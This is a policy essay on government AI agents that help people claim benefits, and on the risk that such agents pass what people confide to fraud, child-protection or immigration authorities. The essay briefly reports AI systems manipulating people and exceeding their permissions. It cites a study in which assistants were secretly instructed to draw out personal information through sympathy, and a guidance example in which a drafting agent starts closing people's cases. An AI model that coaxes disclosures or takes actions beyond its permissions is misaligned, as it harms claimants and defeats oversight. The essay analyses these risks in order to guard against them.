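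People also lose a great deal when governments wait for them to apply. Policy in Practice, a company that sells benefits software to councils, estimated in 2025 that people in Britain miss out on about £24 billion a year in support. The company has a commercial interest in a high estimate, but official statistics show that roughly a third of pensioner households entitled to Pension Credit, a top-up for those on low incomes, do not receive it.

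Some of the best evidence that records can help comes from an experiment that did not use AI. Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo (2019) studied about 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania whose public health insurance records suggested that they qualified for food benefits they were not getting. Over nine months, 6% of people who were not contacted enrolled, compared with 11% of those who received a letter and 18% of those whose letter also offered help applying by phone.

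Practical help achieved more than information alone, which supports the argument for a relational agent over an information chatbot. But people gave that help, so an agent would need its own trial. Those who responded were healthier, on average, and entitled to smaller benefits than those who enrolled unprompted. An offer of help may first reach the people best able to take it up.

Governments can pay some benefits without an application. Canada announced in October 2025 that its tax agency would begin filing returns automatically for some people on low incomes, so that they receive benefits that depend on a return. Automatic filing reaches people who would never talk to an AI agent. It works only where the agency already knows their income, so someone paid in cash would still need help from a person or an AI agent.

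### Language, disability and age

An agent can also leave people out if it becomes the main way to use a service. The Office for National Statistics found that in early 2020, 99% of British adults under 45 had used the internet in the previous three months, compared with 81% of disabled adults and 54% of people aged 75 and over. The gaps have probably narrowed since then, but the people still offline are often those entitled to claim the most.

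A voice agent on an ordinary telephone could reach some of the people missing from the records, if it understood their speech. Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system, on recordings that included people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences. This was more common for speakers with aphasia, probably because they paused for longer. People who have had a stroke are among those who might call about a disability benefit.

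A good agent could explain a form in Punjabi at midnight, when no interpreter is available, but language can also be a barrier to using one. Yiqiao Jin and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 answered health questions less accurately in Spanish, Chinese and Hindi than in English. Current models are much better, though an agency should still test its agent in each language it offers. ISED promises that the federal government's AI systems will work equally well in English and French, which does not help someone who speaks mainly Cree or Punjabi.

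The Senate committee heard that AI could make services easier to use for older people, disabled people and those who speak neither English nor French. It also heard about tools that fail to meet accessibility needs, and it asked for more positive examples in the next phase of its study. An agency could supply that evidence by publishing how many entitled people in each group receive their benefits before and after it introduces an agent. The count would have to include people who never use the agent, whom a survey of satisfied users would miss.

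## When the agent that helps also reports to the state

Confiding in an agent can be dangerous even when it reads accurate records and treats every group fairly. People tell a trusted agent things they would never put on a form, and the body that runs it may also investigate benefit fraud, protect children or pass names to immigration officers.

Suppose the mother whose son has cerebral palsy tells the council's agent that she is exhausted. She says her former husband now sleeps at the flat three nights a week to help, and that last Tuesday she lost her temper and grabbed her son's arm. An agent that existed only to help would suggest a few days of respite care. A fraud investigator reading the same transcript might suspect an undeclared partner, and a child protection worker might open a file on her. If the father's visa had expired, an immigration officer reading it would learn where he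 sleeps.

Human caseworkers have always had a conflict between helping people and reporting on them to the state, but most people know about it and choose their words carefully at the benefits office. A caseworker also forgets most of what people say, whereas an agent's operator can search the exact words of a million conversations years later, for a purpose nobody had thought of at the time.

### What people tell a machine

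People seem to be more candid with a machine than with a person. In 2014, Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California had 239 people talk to an animated interviewer on a screen. They told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer and others that a person did. Those who believed a computer was in control reported less fear of revealing themselves, tried less hard to make a good impression and showed more sadness.

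A 2017 follow-up is closer to a public agency's situation. American service members back from Afghanistan reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress to the animated interviewer than on the military's official health form, which goes on their record. They also reported more to it than on an anonymous copy of the form, so fear for their careers can't be the whole explanation. This group was small, and in a second, larger group the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

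Designers can increase this candour. Youngme Moon showed in 2000 that people gave more intimate answers to a computer that first offered a detail about itself, even a trivial one such as its processor speed. Xiao Zhan and colleagues (2025) had 502 people chat with language-model assistants, some of which the researchers had secretly instructed to collect personal information. The most effective ones offered sympathy and shared something in return, and people felt little more at risk with them. An agency could get the same result without bad intentions, because an agent designed to be warm may collect more than its task requires.

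People also rely on what these systems tell them. In experiments with 288 people, Eike Schneiders and colleagues (2025) found that participants were more willing to act on ChatGPT's legal advice than on a lawyer's when they did not know the source, and about equally willing when they did. If the agent suggested that the mother declare the father's visits "to be safe", she might do it without asking whose interests the advice served.

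None of these experiments involved a government agent with the power to report people. People might become much less candid if they heard that a neighbour had lost a benefit because of something she told such an agent.

### More trust, less control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, had about 1,200 people in the UK read short descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare claims and bail. Some read about human officials, some about an AI system with practical benefits, and others about an AI system with the same benefits and one drawback: the state could no longer manage without it, nobody could properly scrutinise it, or people could not effectively challenge it.

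Reading about the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. It also increased people's sense that they had lost control, from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a seven-point scale. When people also read about any of the drawbacks, that sense rose to about 5.4 and trust fell below its level for human officials. About two-thirds of people then wanted the state to use less AI.

The comparison is slightly unfair to AI, because nobody read about the drawbacks of human officials, who can also be hard to challenge. Agencies should worry more about a result that avoids this problem: even people who read only about AI's benefits felt less in control. A pilot that measured only trust or satisfaction would miss this loss of control.

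The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *How might artificial intelligence affect the trustworthiness of public service delivery?* describes how participants in Australian government workshops reacted to a future in which people who share more data get better services. They called this coercive and feared that it would penalise people who already distrust the state, including many First Nations people. Community representatives expected a growing share of the population to withdraw from public services, while experts expected only a few people to. Participants also worried about what future governments might do with the data.

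### How American health records reached immigration officers

In March 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against "information silos". It directed federal agencies to share unclassified records with one another and to seek data from state programs that receive federal money. The stated aim was to stop waste and fraud, which can be harder to detect when records are kept separately.

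The courts have not imposed a general ban on joining databases. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, use Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. In January 2026 the Justice Department admitted in that case that team members had shared data through an outside server that the Social Security Administration had not approved. Rulings on tax records have conflicted. The tax agency agreed in April 2025 to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) find people's addresses, and later gave it about 47,000. A judge in Washington found the sharing unlawful that November, but in a different case in February 2026, an appeals court refused to block the agreement.

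The Medicaid case most closely resembles the problem of a helpful agent. Medicaid is public health insurance for people on low incomes. People in the country illegally cannot get full federal coverage, but Medicaid pays hospitals for their emergency treatment, and some states insure them with state money. Federal files therefore contain their details. For years the health department had told people that it would not use such information for immigration enforcement, and ICE had given a similar written assurance in 2013.

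In June 2025, the health department gave ICE's parent department data on Medicaid enrollees in several states, including California. Twenty states sued, and in August Judge Vince Chhabria ordered the federal government to stop sharing their data for immigration enforcement. He objected that the agencies had abandoned a long-standing policy without properly explaining why, but he did not rule that such sharing was always illegal.

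The agencies then gave an explanation. In late December, Chhabria let ICE use basic facts about people in the country unlawfully, such as their addresses, phone numbers and dates of birth. He kept the ban on sharing medical details and the records of citizens and lawful permanent residents in the 22 states involved by then.

Court filings in July 2026 showed that Medicaid officials had improperly shared data about millions of people with ICE, which had passed the data to Palantir (Joffe-Block, 2026, *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*). A court can order an agency to stop using such data, but confirming that every copy has been deleted is much harder.

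The scope of the order is also unsettled. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that the judge told the states and the administration to agree on it. He was unsure how the order should apply to people with Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, a program that protects from deportation some people who came to the country as children.

The addresses in the files were useful to ICE even without diagnoses. The news site 404 Media reported in January 2026 that a Palantir tool called ELITE maps possible deportation targets for officers and scores how reliable each address is. The site also reported that the health department supplies some of the addresses. Seeing a doctor can therefore still be dangerous if a legal limit protects medical details but allows addresses to be released.

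In a survey by the health research organisation KFF and the *New York Times* in autumn 2025, 14% of immigrant adults said that they or a relative had avoided medical care since January because of immigration concerns. Among people who were probably undocumented, the figure was 48%. The survey can't separate the effect of the Medicaid transfer from that of raids and arrests.

An older study is better evidence that linking databases can itself frighten people away. Between 2008 and 2013, the Secure Communities program searched immigration records for the fingerprints of everyone local police arrested. It reached counties at different times, which let the economists Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang compare them. They found that Hispanic citizens became less likely to use food benefits and subsidised health insurance where the program operated. These citizens could not be deported, but many had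 relatives or friends they might have feared exposing. A public agent that shared information with immigration officers could similarly lose users who were not at risk themselves.

### A wall between help and enforcement

The most direct protection is a law that keeps investigators out of the agent's memory and forbids the agency to send them what people tell the agent. It has to be a law because officials can withdraw a policy, as they did with Medicaid. Britain has moved in the opposite direction by including the detection of crime in its 2025 list of compatible purposes.

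Not storing information is safer than any legal protection, because a law can change after people have spoken. American law protected the confidentiality of census answers until Congress lifted the protection in 1942. The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer later found that the Census Bureau had given the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area.

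A complete ban on state access to conversations with the agent would also protect someone who used it to run a large fraud. Lawmakers could allow access only with a judge's warrant that named one person and a serious suspected crime. This would allow real investigations while preventing searches through everybody's conversations.

The wall between the agent and investigators must also cover whatever the agency derives from a conversation. Even if the agent could not send investigators the mother's transcript, marking her file "household may have changed" might be enough to start an inquiry.

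### Loyalty and the duty to report abuse

The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed in 2021 that organisations owe a duty of loyalty to the people whose data they hold, and so may not use that data or design their technology in ways that conflict with those people's best interests. A public agent under this duty could not coax the mother into revealing more than her request required. It could refuse to help her lie on a form, but it would have to warn her before she described who sleeps at the flat.

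Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to a related proposal in 2019, arguing that a company can't be fully loyal to both its users and its shareholders. A benefits agency has a similar difficulty because it also has duties to taxpayers and children. A duty of loyalty would work best if it applied to a separate unit that ran the agent and had no fraud targets.

An agent's loyalty to a parent has to give way when a child is in danger. In Ontario, anyone who has reasonable grounds to suspect that a child needs protection must report it, even if the information is confidential. The duty applies to people, so it would cover a council worker who reads a transcript but not the agent itself. The number of reports would therefore depend partly on how many conversations staff read. Staff might leave a child in danger if they read none, but reading every conversation would make the agent a means of surveillance.

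The agency could let software choose which conversations staff should see. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 families use the agent and serious abuse is taking place in 1,000 of them. If the software flags 90% of those families and 5% of the others, it will flag 900 families correctly and 4,950 wrongly, so about 85% of the flags will be false. When abuse is rare, even a small error rate among other families can produce mostly false alarms.

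Mandatory reporting can also keep victims silent. Carrie Lippy and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,462 survivors of partner violence who had contacted an American hotline. More than a third had at some point avoided asking someone for help because they feared that person would have to report the violence. The survey missed those who were too afraid to contact the hotline.

The least bad rule is probably for the agent to explain what staff must report before a parent discloses anything reportable, and for a trained person to review each flag before anyone contacts the family. Some parents will stop talking when they hear the warning, but without it they might first learn of the reporting requirement when a social worker comes to the door.

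### Memory that people can inspect and erase

Verì designed a companion agent, Gumi, whose memory the user partly controls. Gumi may recall only what the user has confirmed, in the user's own words. Each note can have an expiry date and a limit on how often Gumi may mention it. Verì and one other person tried it for about a month in 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well this works.

User control in this design also has limits. Verì specified that deleting a note should remove it throughout the system but has not confirmed that it does. A screen where users could challenge entries is still future work. When the software detects a worrying pattern, it creates a "safety signal" for the researchers, while Gumi receives only an instruction, such as to slow down. That may be sensible in a supervised study. In a government agent, the same design could let the mother edit the agent's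 memory while officials kept a separate file about her that she never saw.

Erasure can conflict with accountability. The Government of Canada advises departments to log all of an agent's actions in a system the agent cannot change, and to keep the records the law requires. Without such a log, the mother could not prove that the agent gave her bad advice. A department could reduce the conflict by recording which files the agent opened and what it did, but not the full conversation. The guidance partly supports this by advising departments to log the exact details sent to a tool only where oversight, security or program integrity requires it.

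Courts can also override deletion. In the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve chats that users had deleted. OpenAI had to keep saving newly deleted chats until September.

Expiry dates help people who never check their notes, but no single period suits every note. A remark that the mother is exhausted should probably disappear within weeks, but a note that her son can't climb stairs should last until someone confirms a change. The Robodebt inquiry's warning about losing markers of vulnerability also applies to notes like the one about her son. Expiry dates also don't delete copies an investigator has already made.

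### An agent outside government

The mother could instead use an agent run by a charity, a trade union or a company, so that the council would not hold her conversations. The authorities might still get them through the courts. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney–client privilege did not protect a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude.

Companies also report users on their own initiative. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its reviewers might refer a user to the police over an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. But failing to report can be worse than reporting: OpenAI had banned an account belonging to the person who later carried out the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but had not told the police before the attack.

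An agent run outside government depends on it to retrieve records and submit claims, so the government could make reporting a condition of access. A charity that relied on council funding would find it hard to refuse. But running the agent outside government has one clear advantage, because officials normally have to ask the operator for a particular person's conversations and give a legal reason, whereas an agency that runs its own agent may be able to search everyone's.

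### Estonia's record of who looked

All these limits depend on somebody noticing when an official breaks them. Estonia lets people do some of the checking themselves.

X-Road, the exchange that Estonian public bodies have used since 2001, sends data directly between organisations instead of storing everyone's records in one place. Each organisation connects through its own security server. If the benefits office needs an address from the population register, the office's server signs and encrypts the request and sends it to the register's server. That server checks whether the office may use this service and returns the answer. Both servers keep signed, time-stamped logs, so neither organisation can easily deny the exchange later.

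The data tracker lists some of this activity on the state portal, where people can see which body used their data, when, and for what purpose. Someone who doesn't recognise an entry can ask the body to explain it or complain to the Data Protection Inspectorate. The risk of being caught probably deters some snooping, but the inspectorate has still penalised police officers and health workers for looking people up without a work reason.

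The tracker covers only the databases that their custodians have connected to it. It can miss a lookup by a custodian's own staff, because that request may never cross X-Road. The law also lets authorities hide some criminal and security inquiries. Even when a lookup is shown, the person has to log in and recognise that something is wrong.

A complete log would not make a request lawful. In 2025, Estonia's Chancellor of Justice, who acts as an ombudsman, found that agencies had been obtaining people's bank information through a state register without an adequate legal basis. Logging also doesn't stop every theft. In 2021, a hacker exploited a flaw in a state service and downloaded 286,438 identity-document photographs.

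For an AI agent, a list of lookups would not be enough. It could show the mother that the council's agent had read her son's appointment history in March, but not that the agent had concluded from it that she was neglecting him. If Bürokratt gains access to personal files, Estonians will need to see what it saves and infers as well as which files it opens.

### Registers and impact assessments

Canada and Britain publish information about AI systems but not about each person's file. Canada launched a federal AI register in November 2025 with more than 400 entries, and the Government of Canada's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government* still labels it a "Minimum Viable Product". The register can help a journalist find out that a department uses an agent, but the mother can't use it to find out whether the agent has discussed her with investigators.

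Federal departments must also complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they automate administrative decisions. The department answers a questionnaire, and the score places the system at one of four levels. The system may make the final decision at levels I and II, but a person must make it at levels III and IV.

If the department earns at least 80% of the available points for reducing risks, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. A system at 55% of the maximum, which is level III, would then fall to level II. The deduction rewards careful work, but it can also remove the requirement for a human decision from a system whose underlying risks haven't changed. Since the department answers the questions itself, an outsider should check the answers.

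A department might avoid this process for a relational agent. The assessment applies to systems that make or support administrative decisions, and the department could argue that its agent only gives advice. But if an official later used the agent's notes to stop a benefit, the agent would in practice have supported that decision.

The Government of Canada's guidance on agents is more practical. It advises departments to name a person accountable for each agent, to pause the agent if its ownership becomes unclear, and to keep an off switch outside the agent's control. It also says agents should start with permission only to read and draft. In one of the guide's examples, an agent that should only draft replies begins closing people's cases during a busy period. Monitoring catches the error, and staff reopen the cases.

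These measures suit an agent that exceeds its permissions, but they would not necessarily stop a referral to fraud investigators, because the department might have authorised it. To prevent such referrals, the department would have to list them among the agent's forbidden actions.

Britain's equivalent is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which central departments publish a description of each tool that significantly affects decisions or deals directly with the public. In January 2026 an MP asked how many AI tools central government was using and how it enforced compliance with the standard. The minister's reply said departments were deploying "a growing number" (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). Late that year the government acknowledged that it does not centrally track which AI models departments use. Without a central list, nobody can easily tell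 which records are missing, or which services to check when a model has a dangerous flaw.

Parliamentary questions do not always produce the missing information. In October 2026 another MP asked the Department for Work and Pensions what discussions it had held with the government's cyber-security bodies about buying AI. According to UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), the department replied that suppliers must provide security evidence and that checks continue throughout a contract, but it did not mention any discussions with those bodies.

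### The attack on Britain's welfare department

Less than four weeks after that answer, someone attacked the department's systems. ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026) reported on 28 November that the department had confirmed the attack was deliberate. Staff had detected an attempt to gain unauthorised access two days earlier and taken a range of services offline as a precaution. The department reported no evidence that personal details were compromised, and it continued to pay pensions and benefits, according to Pylas (2026), in *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*.

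Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the attack was "AI-enabled". Martin (2026) reported in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that Downing Street said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools. Neither explained whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. By 3 December people could use their Universal Credit accounts again, though Peters (2026) reported in *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* that access might still be intermittent.

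Nothing published so far links the attack to an AI agent or supplier that the department used. But a relational agent would make a similar attack more harmful. An attacker who got into its memory could read what claimants had said about their marriages and debts, as well as their payment records. People who depended on the agent would also lose access to it whenever the department took its systems offline, so they would still need a phone line and an office.

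### Contesting what an agent inferred

Suppose the agent has concluded from three missed appointments and one bad day that a boy may be at risk. His mother could correct a wrong date of birth with a birth certificate, but no document proves that she is not neglectful, so she would have to challenge the agent's reasoning.

She would first need to see the inference. Under the GDPR she can ask for her personal data, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that even an examiner's comments on an exam script can be the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, an agent's opinion of her could also be her personal data. The agency should show her which entries and remarks led to that opinion, so that she can explain that the appointment letters went to an old address.

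If a decision follows, she may have further rights. The court ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it. An agency might therefore not be able to avoid the rules just by having an official approve whatever the agent suggests. In February 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how such a system used their data, not just a list of formulas.

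The agency may refuse to delete the inference because it is an opinion and not a factual error. Under Canada's Privacy Act, if a federal department refuses a correction, the person can require it to attach a note of what she asked for. She can also require it to notify anyone to whom it disclosed the information for an administrative purpose in the previous two years. Notification is useful when an agent made the inference, because an inference that has spread to other offices will do harm even if the first office changes its mind.

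These rights are weakest when the agent's two roles conflict most. British law lets a public body withhold personal data if releasing it would be likely to hamper the prevention or detection of crime, so the mother might be able to read the agent's note about respite care but not its note about fraud. EU law on police data offers a partial remedy. When the police restrict access, a person can ask the data protection regulator to check the file for them. Governments could give an independent inspector the power to check public agents' files in the same way and to order corrections.

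The inspector could also test the agent without waiting for complaints. Staff could invent claimants who confide in the agent about a new partner or an expired visa, then look for those details in the systems investigators use.

When the agency reviews the mother's case, an official who has not seen the agent's conclusion should examine the underlying facts. If the suspicion rests only on that conclusion, the agency should withdraw the suspicion and tell every office that received it.
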